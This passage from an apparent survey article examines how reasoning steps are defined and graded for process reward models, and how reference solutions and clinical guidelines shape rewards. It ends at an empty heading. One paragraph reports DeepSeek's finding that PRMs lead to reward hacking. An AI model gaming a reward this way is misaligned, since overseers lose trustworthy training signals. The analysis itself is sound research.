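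These models write fairly short solutions. Xiong and colleagues observe that most open models trained to reason at length produce more than 150 steps per solution when steps are separated by blank lines, with each step about 30 tokens long. They expect self-division to help most with these models but didn't have the resources to try it. If each step scored 0.95, the product over 150 steps would be below 0.0005, so a product score would be useless for such long solutions unless the step scores were extremely close to 1.

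It takes less work to ask for the divisions in the prompt. *Towards Generalizable Reasoning* (2026) tells the model to put tags around each step, then rewards the steps one by one. The model therefore decides what counts as a step, and training can push it toward whatever division earns the most reward. Under the sum in the table above, that would mean dividing the reasoning as finely as possible.

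### Cutting where the score shifts

A PRM can also decide where the steps are. Text Technology Lab's *RTPRMBase (PRM-based segmentation via step reward shifts)* describes software that first splits a trace into sentences or clauses and has a PRM score each one. At each possible boundary, it compares the average score of the next four pieces with that of the previous four:

shift_i = average(r_i, …, r_{i+3}) − average(r_{i−4}, …, r_{i−1}).

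If four sentences scoring 0.9 come before four scoring 0.5, the shift is −0.4. The software ignores the sign and cuts the trace where the shift is large compared with its other shifts.

The documentation gives no test results, and the rule has two apparent weaknesses. First, a shift counts as large by default if it is above the 60th percentile, so roughly 40% of the possible boundaries qualify however small the shifts are. In a flawless solution, where the scores hardly change, noise would cause most of the cuts. Second, the rule is circular when the aim is to grade steps, because it needs step scores to decide where the steps are. The PRM it uses was trained on PRM800K, so the judgments of OpenAI's labellers about good steps influence where steps begin.

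Text Technology Lab's *Available Engines* lists more than fifteen methods, including this one. Others are based on changes of topic, logical entailment or a language model's judgment. The software can combine several methods on the same trace.

### Would people cut in the same places?

Choosing among these rules would be easier if people agreed on where steps begin, but the little evidence available suggests they agree only loosely. In *Trajectories That Segment Themselves* (2026), AI agents working on software declared when each stage of a task had ended. The paper's first author then read 13 of their records without seeing the declarations and marked where the stages seemed to change. These marks fell within one step of 24 of the 40 declared boundaries, about twice as many as random marks would match. But the author had placed 62 marks in all, so a person and an agent can broadly agree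 on where stages change and still disagree about how many there are.

Linguists have faced the same problem when dividing ordinary prose into sections. *Linear Segmentation and Segment Significance* (1998) reported on 20 articles, each divided by at least four people. On average, a judge agreed with the majority only 62.4% of the time, and kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.331. The paper cites earlier work that attributed such disagreement to some people marking a break at every small shift and others only at major ones. *Segmentation Similarity and Agreement* (2012) concluded that researchers should not treat any one person's division as the true one.

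### After the first mistake

Even when it is settled where each step begins and ends, it can be unclear how to mark a step. Take the slip in Route A, where line 5 reads 5x = 6x − 7 and line 6 concludes that x = 7. Line 6 follows from line 5, but it is false. A grader checking whether the step follows would pass it, but one checking whether it is true would fail it. The founding studies avoided the problem by convention, either failing every line after the first mistake or leaving those lines unmarked.

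Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, argue that the correctness of a single step is ill-defined after an error, because later steps inherit the error. They label prefixes instead. A prefix is the problem plus all the steps up to a certain point, and its label is 1 if it contains an error and 0 if it doesn't. For the faulty version of Route A, the labels are 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1. Once a label is 1, all later labels are also 1, because adding steps doesn't remove an error. The label of the whole solution is the highest of these labels.

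The two conventions can give very different counts. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* had a judge mark each step of 1,000 solutions independently, and found that 49.9% of the steps in wrong-answer solutions were correct. Prefix labels would not count any of those correct steps as error-free if they came after a mistake.

Prefix labels also make the cuts less important. Splitting a sound step in two just adds another 0, and splitting a faulty one shows more precisely where the error is, but neither changes the overall verdict. A trained model only estimates these labels, so its scores can still depend on the cuts. Jia and colleagues cut at blank lines, as most other researchers do.

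They train their PRM on final answers alone. The model predicts an error probability p_t for each prefix, and a weighted average turns these into a prediction for the whole solution:

P = Σ w_t p_t, with w_t proportional to e^(p_t/α).

Prefixes that look wrong get more weight, and the number α controls how much more. For three prefixes with error probabilities of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9, setting α to 1 gives a weighted average of 0.52, between the plain average of 0.37 and the maximum of 0.9. The maximum would fit the definition better, but when the researchers tried it, the PRM soon turned into an ORM, making meaningful predictions only at the last prefix.

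On ProcessBench, their seven-billion-parameter PRM averaged 40.2. The best of the other methods they trained without human step labels averaged 38.1, but it scored higher on the two hardest of the four problem sets. They acknowledge that PRMs trained on human step labels still do better.

Prefix labels are awkward for reasoning that corrects itself. If a model makes a mistake and corrects it two lines later, every later prefix still contains the mistake, even though the final argument is fine. Jia and colleagues leave self-correction out of their main analysis and handle it with a separate adjustment. This is a large exception, because models that reason at length often correct themselves.

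### Giving up on step rewards, and coming back

The difficulty of defining a step is one reason DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, gave for not using PRMs in training. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, January 2025) lists PRMs among the company's unsuccessful attempts and gives three reasons. It is hard to define a fine-grained step in general reasoning. It is also hard to tell whether a step is correct, since automatic labels may be poor and human ones don't scale. Finally, a PRM leads to reward hacking, so developers have to keep retraining it, which takes computing power and complicates the whole process. DeepSeek still found PRMs good at ranking finished solutions and helping to guide a search, and added that its failures didn't prove the approach unworkable. It published no figures for the attempt, so outsiders can't tell how much the difficulty of defining a step contributed to the failure.

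A later study, *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (Liu, Dhole and colleagues, 2025), tested several definitions of a step. The researchers trained three small models to answer a question only if the given facts settled it. One set of problems hid a chain of equations in statements about restaurant dish prices, and the other used chains of logical rules. The researchers split the models' reasoning by sentence, by line break and by explicit step tags. They based step rewards on a language model's verdicts, on matching intermediate values and on measures of the model's uncertainty. None of these methods gave a useful training signal for any model on either set of problems.

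Vague steps can't fully explain why rewards for separate steps failed. For the restaurant problems, the prompt asked for each tagged step to work out the price of exactly one dish, so it was clear what counted as a step. The problems were also hard for ordinary reinforcement learning. With outcome rewards alone, all three models ended up answering "Unknown" to every restaurant question, which was right half the time. Adding a complete correct solution to each batch of the model's own attempts raised the accuracy of the largest Qwen-3 model tested, with 1.7 billion parameters, from 50.0% to 99.3%. This result may only hold for problems where a program can generate the solution.

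Researchers have nevertheless kept working on step rewards, often without a separate PRM. *Stabilizing Efficient Reasoning with Step-Level Advantage Selection* (2026) splits reasoning at blank lines and ranks the steps by the model's own confidence. It cites the same worries about reward hacking and cost as DeepSeek. Its rankings agreed closely with those of a PRM (0.90 on a scale where 1 is perfect), though this measure can be high even for a poor ranking if most steps have similar scores. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards* reports a large improvement over reinforcement-learning baselines on six reasoning benchmarks, so step rewards can work in training. Neither result settles what counts as a step, and in August 2026 *Reasoning Jury* was still using its modified blank-line rule because it lacked a specialised segmentation model.

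### The same problem in mathematics

Mathematicians have no agreed test of when two proofs are the same. In 1900, David Hilbert considered adding a question about the simplest proofs of theorems to his list of open problems, but left it out. Answering it would require a way to compare proofs, and counting steps works only if everyone counts them the same way.

In the 1970s, the logician Dag Prawitz proposed one well-known test for whether two formal proofs are the same. The test removes the detours from both, such as a general result that a proof establishes but uses only in a special case, and treats the proofs as the same if what remains is identical. But removing detours can make a proof enormously longer, and a detour may be the idea that a mathematician would consider central to the argument. Reasonable people could also disagree about whether the change of variable between Routes A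 and B makes a new proof.

Writing the proof in a formal system does give it definite steps, since each step is one use of a rule, but the number of steps depends on which rules the system has. If the system has a rule for solving linear equations, Route A gets from 5x = 6x − 14 to x = 14 in one step. If it has only the basic laws of arithmetic, Route A has to add 14 to both sides, subtract 5x from both sides, take out the common factor x, work out that 6 − 5 is 1, and replace 1 times x with x. Both versions are complete and correct, and the people who designed the system decided whether that line of Route A is one step or five.

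## Does comparison with one worked solution mark down other valid routes?

Whether comparison with a worked solution marks down other valid routes depends mostly on how the grader makes the comparison. Graders that measure how closely a trace resembles the reference solution do mark down valid alternatives. This happens less when a capable model consults the reference while judging the reasoning, at least if its instructions allow for other routes.

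### Scoring Route B against Route A

Suppose Route A is the reference solution, and a grader passes a line of Route B only if Route A makes the same statement. Only the last of Route B's five lines passes, because both routes end with a numerator of 14, so Route B scores 0.2. If the grader instead counts how many of Route A's six lines appear in Route B, the score is 0.17. The faulty version of Route A, with the slip in line 5 and the wrong answer, scores 0.67 under either rule because its first four lines match. It therefore scores more than three times as high as Route B, even though Route B is correct.

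*EngTrace* (2025), a benchmark of engineering problems, includes a similar case. A correct derivation scored 1/3 because it took a valid route that bypassed two of the expected milestones. The researchers printed the case to show what their coverage score leaves out. They also gave their judge model a label for steps that are correct but follow a different method.

A more lenient matcher could match lines that serve the same purpose. Route B's second line relates the numerator to the denominator, as Route A's second and third lines do. Route B's third and fourth lines correspond to Route A's last two after the change of variable. A matcher that accounted for that change could pass all five lines.

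But the matcher would have to account for k being half the numerator. If Route B were the reference, a matcher that ignored which letter a line uses would pass both wrong lines in the faulty Route A. A matcher that can tell these cases apart is close to checking the mathematics independently.

### Letting a model do the matching

*SPARE*, by Rizvi, Zhu and Gurevych, uses a language model to match the trace to the reference solution. The model receives the question, the reference solution and the trace, then evaluates the trace one step at a time. For each step, it lists the relevant reference steps, sentences of the question and other steps of the trace. It then explains its verdict and labels the step correct or incorrect.

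The model can link one step to several others, which helps when the trace and the reference have steps of different sizes. If the reference has two steps, 10 − 4 = 6 candies and then 6 + 6 = 12, a single line in the trace, 10 + 6 − 4 = 12, can match both. About 20% of the steps the researchers labelled by hand needed such a link.

The researchers say that SPARE does not penalise valid alternative paths, and its design does allow them. Route B's second line follows from a sentence in the problem and its later lines follow from earlier ones, so the model could pass the whole route without finding a match in Route A. But the model's instructions, printed in the extended version, *SPARE* (2025), are ambiguous. They tell it to fail any step that "doesn't match or is factually incorrect" with respect to the reference and the question, but the accompanying list of errors counts a missing match as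 an error only if the step also doesn't follow from the question. A model that took the first instruction literally would fail most of Route B.

One of the printed examples shows how easily a grader can fail a step for not matching the reference solution. The problem asks for the 100th digit after the decimal point in 6/7, whose digits repeat in the block 857142. The reference solution uses the fourth digit of the block, which is 1. The trace used the sixth and wrongly gave it as 0. The human grader failed this step because the reference uses the fourth digit. The verdict is right, but the same reason would fail a solver who noticed that the 102nd digit ends a block and correctly counted back two places.

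Rizvi and colleagues compared SPARE's labels with human ones and found an overall accuracy of 76.2% on MATH problems, almost the same as the 76.4% for rollout labels. But SPARE passed between 81% and 84% of the steps that people considered correct, while the rollout labels passed between 51% and 67%. So grading against a reference solution can reject fewer correct steps than rollouts do. However, these figures combine steps that follow the reference with steps that don't, and the researchers report no separate test of their claim about alternative paths.

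The PRMs trained on these labels tended to accept faulty steps. On the MATH part of ProcessBench, one of them recognised 89.2% of the fully correct solutions but found the first mistake in only 16.0% of the faulty ones.

### Rewarding closeness to a reference

A reference can also shape the reward in training without anyone labelling steps right or wrong. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *P2S*, reward a partial solution for making the rest of a reference solution more likely. Let p_i be the first i steps of a trace, and s_t the part of the reference from point t to the end. The reward for step i is

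r_i = max over t of [log P(s_t | question, p_i) − log P(s_t | question, masked p_i)].

P is the probability that the model being trained gives to the text. The first term includes the trace so far and the second leaves it out, so the difference measures what the trace contributed. If the trace raises the probability of the remaining text from 0.005 to 0.02, the reward is log 4, or about 1.39. Taking the maximum over t means the trace can join the reference at whichever point gives the highest reward.

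With Route A as the reference, Route B's opening would probably get little reward, since writing the fraction as 2k/5k doesn't make Route A's next lines much more likely. But two features of P2S limit this effect. First, the reference is one of the model's own solutions. The model writes several after seeing the right answer, and the researchers keep the one that makes that answer most probable. Second, the path reward applies only when all of the model's attempts at a question have failed, so a correct Route B would keep its full outcome reward.

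A failed attempt along Route B would probably get less partial credit than one along Route A, so training pushes the model towards the reference's route on questions it can't yet answer. The path reward raised a small model's accuracy on a reading-comprehension test from 68.4% to 70.7%, but that result doesn't show how it affected the variety of the model's reasoning.

*ExpRL* (2026) ties the reward more explicitly to the reference solution. Under its prompt, a judge model extracts two to six checkpoints from that solution and rates each step from 1 to 5. A step gets 5 if it directly advances "the Reference path". The scale doesn't clearly cover a sound step on another route, which might get a 3 ("possibly useful but weak") or less.

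Lee, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Rewarding Structural Conformance of Reasoning using Process Mining*, compare only the kinds of step and ignore their content. Process mining is a set of techniques for analysing records of how a process ran. In this system, TACReward, a language model gives each line of reasoning one of 20 labels, such as "Formulate Strategy", "Change of Variable" or "Simplify Expression". Software turns the trace's labels into a small map of the process and tries to replay a stronger teacher model's sequence on it. Each step that one has and the other lacks costs 1, and

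fitness = 1 − (cost of the best alignment) / (cost if nothing aligned).

Precision falls when the trace's map allows kinds of step that the teacher didn't take at that point. The reward is the harmonic mean of fitness and precision, 2 × fitness × precision / (fitness + precision), so it is low if either is low. Lee and colleagues describe fitness as the penalty for missing steps and precision as the penalty for extra ones, but by their formula extra steps lower fitness too.

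This comparison marks Route B down less. One could label Route A's lines as one strategy step, two uses of known facts, two simplifications and a conclusion, and Route B's as a change of variable, one use of known facts, two simplifications and a conclusion. If we compare these sequences directly, without the map, Route B lacks two of Route A's steps and has one extra. That makes 3 differences out of a possible 11, for a fitness of 0.73. The faulty Route A would score a perfect 1, because it has the same kinds of step as the correct version. TACReward therefore needs the separate reward for a right answer that Lee and colleagues combine it with.

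They start by observing that solving by substitution and solving by direct calculation usually have the same basic structure. But "Change of Variable" is one of their labels, so a solver who substitutes may lose marks if the teacher didn't substitute.

Even a small deduction can matter in reinforcement learning, because several common training methods compare a model's attempts at the same problem. Suppose all eight attempts are correct, seven score 0.9 for conformance, and one on an unusual route scores 0.5. The unusual attempt falls below the average of 0.85, so training makes that route less likely. With an outcome reward alone, all eight would score the same and training would favour none of them.

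TACReward improved average accuracy over five benchmarks under three of the four training methods that Lee and colleagues tried. The largest rise was from 17.2% to 30.7%, calculated from the individual scores in the paper, although the paper reports the second average as 32.5%. The reward also worked with weaker teachers. When they replaced a teacher that was right 94% of the time with one that was right 68% of the time, the trained model's score on an Olympiad benchmark fell only from 20.6% to 17.3%. They conclude that the pattern of the teacher's reasoning matters more than its answers. If so, the reward can favour reasoning that follows the pattern of a wrong solution.

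They also suggest that in fields with set procedures, such as loan assessment, people could write the reference sequence directly, much as a clinical guideline could supply one for medicine.

### Adding more reference solutions

One remedy is to write several reference solutions and give each trace its best score against any of them. *Unveiling Fine-Grained Visual Traces* (2026) does this in STEPSTEM, a benchmark of 283 graduate-level problems in science, engineering and mathematics that require both text and a picture. Eight experts assembled the problems, leaving out any for which they couldn't agree on a checkable solution. They looked for alternative solutions themselves and asked two strong models to suggest more. They kept an alternative only if it was correct and took a substantially different route.

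The system first builds a table of similarities between every step of the trace and every step of a reference. For text, it calculates similarity from numbers inside a language model that measure how strongly the model links one word to another. For pictures, it compares each generated image with the regions that experts marked in the reference. It then aligns the text steps using dynamic programming, which builds the best overall pairing from the best pairings of shorter stretches.

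The pairing can skip steps but can't cross over. If step 2 of the trace pairs with step 4 of the reference, step 3 of the trace can't pair with step 1. A solver who does two independent calculations in the opposite order therefore can't get credit for both here. To make up for this, a judge model also checks what share of the reference's key points appear anywhere in the trace. With L for the alignment score and G for this coverage score, the combined score is

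S = √((L² + G²)/2).

The system calculates S against each reference and keeps the highest value.

The researchers also compared the best-matching and worst-matching references. They found that the same trace could get substantially different scores depending on the reference, and concluded that a correct, coherent solution can score low against a particular reference.

In one of their examples, the task is to find the angular momentum of two masses rotating about a point. One reference solution adds up each mass's contribution. The other uses the inertia tensor, a matrix that describes how mass is distributed around the point. GPT-5.4, paired with an image generator, matched the first reference best and scored 0.65. Gemini 3.1 Pro matched the second best and scored 0.70. Both got the right answer, but with only one reference, the scoring would have compared one of them with a route it didn't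 take. A third model, Qwen3.5-122B, partly followed the inertia-tensor route but lost part of the final vector, and scored 0.36.

Extra references help only where someone has written them, and 211 of the 283 problems, about three-quarters, still have just one.

| Field | Problems | With a second solution | With a third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | 111 | 34 | 14 |
| Physics | 94 | 30 | 0 |
| Mathematics | 30 | 1 | 0 |
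| Chemistry | 25 | 3 | 0 |
| Other | 23 | 4 | 0 |
| Total | 283 | 72 | 14 |

The researchers say they provide several solutions whenever alternative strategies exist, but they give only one for 29 of the 30 graduate mathematics problems. At least some of those 29 probably have other solutions that nobody found or wrote down.

Adding references also doesn't help when they all share the same requirement. STEPSTEM's references mix text with pictures, and a model that writes only text gets zero for the picture steps. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the joint-highest accuracy on problems with text answers, 38.3%, but its reasoning averaged 42.9 out of 100 on the problems it got right. GPT-5.4 with the image generator averaged 68.8 on problems it got wrong. The penalty is deliberate, because the researchers want to test reasoning with pictures, but it means a correct derivation in words can score well below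 a failed one with diagrams.

To check the automatic scores, three experts marked the reasoning of four models on 20 problems. Each expert scored a trace m/N if it covered the first m of a reference's N steps before missing one, and used the best score across the available references. The automatic scores broadly rose and fell with the experts' scores, which the researchers describe as good qualitative agreement.

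The experts used the same references, however, so their agreement can't show that the references are fair to other routes. Their rule is also harsher than the automatic one, since a trace that leaves out the reference's first step scores zero whatever comes after. If the rule were applied literally, Route B would score 0 against Route A, because Route B never calls the numerator x.

### Agents that use tools

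When an AI agent uses tools such as a search engine or a calendar, evaluators often compare the record of its actions with a reference. But two agents can reach the same result in different ways. One might look up a colleague's address before checking the calendar, and another afterwards. In *DynSTEER*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) criticise existing evaluators for relying mostly on a single reference path and so penalising legitimate strategies.

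Their alternative is a graph of milestones. Before the agent starts, a language model drafts several plans for the task. Software discards plans that break basic rules and keeps each milestone that appears in more than half of the remaining plans. It applies the same test to the order of the milestones, so the agent has to follow an order only if most of those plans share it.

This tolerates more routes than a single path does, but the vote still favours common ones. If four out of five plans for the fraction problem used cross-multiplication, it would become a milestone and Route B would miss it. The system can also stop an agent that goes too long without reaching a new milestone. On ToolSandbox, a test of tool use, it stopped between 17% and 27% of runs, depending on the model, for this and other reasons. Many of those runs would presumably have failed anyway, but an agent making progress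 along an unlisted route could look stuck.

Shi and colleagues report that their method improved "discriminability" by over 85% compared with evaluating whole records. Discriminability measures how well the scores separate one model from another, which is useful for a benchmark but doesn't show whether the method treats valid routes equally.

Other researchers still use single reference plans. *From Atomic to Agentic* (Kuang, Li and colleagues, 2026) asked models to plan solutions to mathematics problems without carrying them out. A judge model then compared each plan's steps, sub-goals and logic with those of one reference plan. GPT-5.2 scored 85.1 out of 100. Qwen3-235B, a large model trained to reason, scored 7.2, while its much smaller relative Qwen3-32B scored 40.2. This odd result probably reflects something besides planning skill, such as how the plans were laid out or how large their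 steps were. With only one reference plan, it is hard to tell whether a low-scoring plan is bad or just takes a different route.

### How competitions mark an unexpected proof

Mathematics competitions have long had to mark proofs that nobody expected. At the International Mathematical Olympiad, each problem is worth seven points, and the marking scheme often shows how to award them for each of several known approaches. If a contestant uses an approach that the scheme doesn't list, the contestant's team leaders and the coordinators, who mark on the organisers' behalf, discuss how many points it should get.

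Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, used a similar approach to mark 435 AI-written proofs for 145 competition problems. A language model drafted a marking scheme for each problem from its reference solutions, and five experienced competitors marked the proofs. The researchers told the markers to treat the scheme as a detailed guide to the expected path rather than a rigid checklist, so that valid new methods would get credit. More than one person marked 41% of the proofs. On those proofs, the markers' scores were within one point of each other 87.5% of the time, and they settled disagreements by discussion.

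One problem from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad asks for a proof that a certain polynomial has a root that is not a real number. The marking scheme gives one point for simplifying the problem, two for showing that two related polynomials have a zero coefficient in the same position, two for deducing that another polynomial has two zero coefficients in a row, and two for proving that such a polynomial can't have all distinct real roots. The scheme accepts either of two classical theorems for the last step, but it has no allocation of points for a proof with a different overall structure, so the marker has to work one out.

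Automated graders get very different instructions about such proofs. In *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), the prompt for writing marking schemes tells a model to treat the official solution as authoritative and to include another approach only if that solution does. *QED-Nano* (2026) tells its grader to match the steps of a valid alternative method to checkpoints with the same logical role, and to award points accordingly. *RefGrader* (2025) also accepts alternative main steps, but gives no points for one that is incompletely justified. By contrast, the Olympiad scheme above gives one of the two points for an incomplete proof of the last part.

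That difference matters when the scores are used as rewards, because a model learning to prove hard theorems produces many incomplete proofs. If only the listed approach earns partial credit, training will favour it over another valid one long before the model can finish a proof with either.

### Does a reference only anchor the judge?

Supporters of reference-based grading can reply that a judge can use the reference to see where the difficulties lie and what a complete argument must include, and still accept a solution that takes another route.

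There is good evidence that a reference solution helps models grade proofs more accurately. Ma and colleagues compared models' scores with experts' scores. With no reference material, OpenAI's o3 was off by an average of 1.68 points out of 7, and its scores were 0.92 points too high on average. The average error fell to 1.33 with the reference solution, 1.07 with the marking scheme, and 0.96 with both, which also left almost no overall bias. Without guidance, o3's main problem was grading too generously, so removing the reference would have let more bad proofs through.

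When given only the scheme, o3 scored proofs 0.38 points too low on average. This may be because it didn't give credit for valid approaches that the scheme didn't list, but the averages cover all the proofs together, so other explanations are possible.

The best evidence for the second half comes from research on agents. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026) tells its judges to test whether a plan would work, and not to treat a departure from the reference path as an error in itself. One judge, Gemini 3 Pro, agreed with people on 92.6% of 54 valid plans that differed from the reference, compared with 92.2% in the test as a whole. The sample is small, but it shows no extra penalty for taking another route.

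The reply is less convincing for weaker judges. When Ma and colleagues gave DeepSeek-R1 a reference solution, its average error fell only from 2.84 points to 2.74, and it still scored proofs far too high. The marking scheme reduced the error to 1.30. So a judge that can't make good use of a worked solution may need a list of checkpoints, which ties it more closely to the expected route. A reference can influence people too, as it did DeepMind's annotators when they wrote corrections with a worked solution on their screen.

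The reply also does not cover systems that use the distance from a reference as the score. In P2S, TACReward and STEPSTEM's step alignment, no judge checks whether an unmatched step is valid, so a valid route can lose marks for being different unless someone has already added it to the references.

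## What happens when an expert guideline becomes the required route?

Training a model to follow an expert guideline makes its reasoning look more like the guideline but can also make its answers worse. The clearest test so far comes from medicine, where committees of doctors publish guidelines on which tests and treatments suit which patients. Many of these guidelines are branching charts, so they already contain something close to a reference solution. *Latent Decision Flow Rewards for Clinical Guideline Reasoning* (Bhatt and Zitnik, October 2026) introduced GUIDER, a training method meant to use these charts without requiring the model to follow a single route.

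### From guideline to decision tree

GUIDER's main test set comes from *MedGUIDE* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2025), which uses guidelines from the National Comprehensive Cancer Network (NCCN), an alliance of American cancer centres. Each branching point in an NCCN decision tree is a question about the patient, such as whether the cancer came back within six months, and each end point, or leaf, is a recommended action. Two medical experts chose trees for 17 common cancers. The team then dropped any tree with loops or ambiguous leaves, which left 55.

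GPT-4o then listed every path from the top of each tree to a leaf, and people checked the lists. The NCCN's experts had chosen the steps, and several language models invented patients to fit the paths. Each question asks for the next step in a patient's care. The options are all the leaves of the tree, and the right answer is the leaf at the end of that patient's path. After filtering for quality, 7,747 of the 16,000 questions remained.

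*MedGuideX* (Shen, Cao and colleagues, 2026) turned guidelines into small computer programs. A language model extracted 4,750 candidate recommendations from 841 American documents, and automated checks cut these to 2,793 working programs. Each program tests facts about a patient, such as age or kidney function, and returns a recommendation, so running it gives both an answer and the route to it. A language model also judged whether each decision tree was clear and complete.

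The team trained a nine-billion-parameter model to imitate written-out versions of these routes, and then rewarded it only for right answers. Its average accuracy on four medical benchmarks rose from 53.29% to 58.85%. When the team added a reward for consistency with the guideline, as judged by a language model, the average was 56.15%. Right answers didn't always come with the right reasoning. On guidelines that the model hadn't seen in training, it chose the right action in 68.3% of cases, but one judge model found a written path that supported the right action in only 58.9% of cases, and another in 60.1%.

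If the aim is to follow a guideline exactly, a program can do it directly. In *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better*, Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026) used a language model to read the patient's record and write up the result, and fixed rules to make the decisions in between. They tested this on MEGA-CDP, a benchmark that requires both a decision path and a conclusion. With the eight-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B, agreement with the reference conclusions rose from 83.2% to 96.3%, but similarity to the reference paths rose only from 77.6% to 80.7%.

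Oddly, a program running the guideline gets nearly every conclusion right but scores only 81% for its path. Differences in wording or layout may explain some of the gap. *Benchmarking Clinical Decision Pathway Adherence in Large Language Models* (2026), which introduced MEGA-CDP, warns that paths are hard to compare because they vary in length and wording, and because models leave out, add or reorder steps.

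### Clinicians' criteria instead of a route

For *FaithMed*, clinicians helped write general criteria for good reasoning rather than a list of steps for each disease. The criteria follow the five stages of evidence-based medicine: ask a clear question, find evidence, appraise it, apply it to the patient and assess the decision. The team started with 26 yes-or-no criteria and used a language model to grade 300 traces from a stronger model against them. They merged criteria whose scores rose and fell together, rewrote those that rarely applied, and removed any that more than 95% or less than 5% of traces passed. This left 15 criteria, and a medical expert made the final edits.

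A criterion that nearly every trace passes barely helps tell good traces from bad ones, but it may still matter clinically. If the stronger model almost always performed a safety check, this procedure could remove the criterion for that check, and the model in training could then skip it without losing marks.

The criteria don't prescribe a medical route, but they still favour a particular style of reasoning. One covers premature closure, the doctors' term for settling on a diagnosis too early. To pass, a trace must name a tempting first idea, point to the clue that counts against it, and switch to a better one. A model that starts with the right diagnosis and keeps it fails. DeepSeek-R1, the stronger model, averaged only 14.6% across the three criteria that include this one.

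Even so, the criteria improved the answers. A four-billion-parameter model averaged 56.5% on seven medical benchmarks when trained with rewards only for right answers, and 61.2% when also rewarded for individual steps that met the criteria. Giving the whole trace a single score on the criteria barely helped (56.8%).

### Who checks the steps

Physicians had a large role in building *MedPRMBench* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether PRMs can find errors in medical reasoning. Language models took sound traces and planted 14 kinds of error in them, such as skipping a safety check or dismissing other possible diagnoses. Then 86 physicians from leading Chinese hospitals reviewed 14,982 candidate examples, and a second physician nearly always checked the first one's work.

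On a blinded sample, the physicians agreed on 84.7% of steps, with a kappa of 0.69. The kappa for DeepMind's annotators was only 0.34 on traces with right answers, but the physicians were judging planted errors, which are probably easier to agree on. The sample also can't show how physicians would grade a sound but unfamiliar route.

The team accepted a physician's correction only if at least two of three language models supported it, and dropped 1,600 candidates whose corrections failed this vote. The rule filters out physicians' mistakes, but also cases where a physician noticed something the models missed. Physician review still raised the share of errors that a trained PRM found by 6.55 percentage points and cut false alarms on sound traces from 5.6% to 2.1%.

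*MedCTA* (Ashraf, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 107 tasks in which an AI agent uses tools to interpret medical images and reports. For each task, a language model that already had the answer drafted a sequence of tool calls. Technical annotators then removed redundant or unreliable steps, and clinicians checked the medical reasoning and could revise it. The benchmark lists every answer when several are medically correct, but it has only one reference sequence per task.

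Specialists can also trace the routes themselves. For *CancerGUIDE* (Unell, Codella and colleagues, 2025), twelve oncologists and one trainee traced 121 lung cancer patients through the NCCN tree. Each case took 46.5 minutes on average, which costs nearly $390 at $500 an hour.

### Path multiplicity and the path-answer gap

Bhatt and Zitnik call a sequence of clinical conditions, decisions and actions a decision flow. They identify two problems with turning a guideline into a reward. One is path multiplicity, which means that several valid flows can support the same correct answer, y*, just as Routes A and B both lead to 14. Z(x; G) is the set of valid flows for a patient x under a guideline G.

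One example is when doctors should use a high-sensitivity troponin test. Troponin is a protein that damaged heart muscle releases into the blood, so the test helps show whether chest pain comes from a heart attack. Guidelines from NICE, the British body that issues clinical guidance, and from the Brazilian Society of Cardiology lead to the same recommendation through different sequences of steps. A grader that had only the British sequence could mark down a model for following the Brazilian one.

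The path-answer gap is a mismatch between the end of a valid flow and the answer to the question. A flow may end with a test to order or a condition the patient must meet, when the answer requires more than that. In the troponin example, the complete answer goes beyond the last step of either flow. So a model can follow a guideline correctly and still give the wrong answer, or reach the right answer through steps that aren't in the guideline.

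There is little evidence on how often doctors take different valid routes to the same decision. In CancerGUIDE, two doctors independently traced paths for 11 of the patients. On average, 69.2% of the steps that either doctor used appeared in both paths, and the doctors chose the same final treatment in seven cases. In the other four, they disagreed twice about whether the patient's past care complied with the guideline, once about what to assume from the record, and once because of a mistake in staging the cancer. None of these four involved two valid routes to one treatment. But 11 cases are very few, and both doctors used the same tree.

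### How GUIDER rewards a flow

GUIDER uses one model in two roles, with a different prompt for each. As the controller, the model proposes possible decision flows. As the policy, it writes its own flow and answers the question without access to those proposals. Each training case comes with one annotated flow from a guideline.

1. The controller writes four candidate flows, each with at most four steps.
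2. Software gives each candidate m a coverage score, s_m, which is the share of the annotated flow's steps that it matches. (The full formula also has a scaling constant, taken as 1 here.)
3. The candidates get weights that add up to 1, with w_m proportional to e^(s_m/0.2). Higher coverage therefore brings a much larger weight.
4. Software compares the policy's flow with each candidate. The overlap, J_m, is the number of distinct words they share divided by the number of distinct words in the two together.
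5. The process reward is R_proc = Σ w_m s_m J_m.
6. A right answer earns 1 + 0.2 × R_proc. A wrong answer earns nothing, however good the flow.

The last rule addresses the path-answer gap by giving no credit to a flow that comes with a wrong answer. Using several candidates is meant to address path multiplicity, but coverage of the single annotated flow affects the reward twice, through the weight and as a multiplier. The table shows the calculation for four hypothetical candidates.

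| Candidate | Coverage of the annotated flow | Weight | Most it can add to R_proc |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.854 | 0.854 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.070 | 0.035 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.070 | 0.035 |
| D | 0.0 | 0.006 | 0 |

Candidate D could be a valid flow from another guideline, but the policy would earn nothing for matching it, even word for word. Matching B earns at most about a twenty-fourth of what matching A does. So the method gives much more credit for variations on the annotated flow than for a real alternative.

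Bhatt and Zitnik acknowledge that counting shared words can miss steps that mean the same thing in different terms. It can also treat opposites as identical, because the software ignores words of one or two characters. "No prior anthracycline exposure" is treated the same as "prior anthracycline exposure", although whether a patient has had this type of drug can decide the treatment. The count also ignores the order of the steps. Giving credit only for right answers reduces the effect of such errors, since a flow with a reversed condition will often lead to a wrong answer.

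The process reward adds at most 0.2 to a right answer, but as with TACReward, small differences can matter when training compares attempts at the same question. GUIDER takes four attempts, subtracts their average reward from each one's reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation. Suppose all four answers are right, but three attempts earn 1.10 and the fourth earns 1.02 because its flow is unusual. The fourth attempt's adjusted score is −1.73, the same as if it had earned 0 for a wrong answer and the others had each earned 1. Within a group like this, training can discourage an unusual route to the right answer as strongly as a wrong answer.

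### What GUIDER achieved

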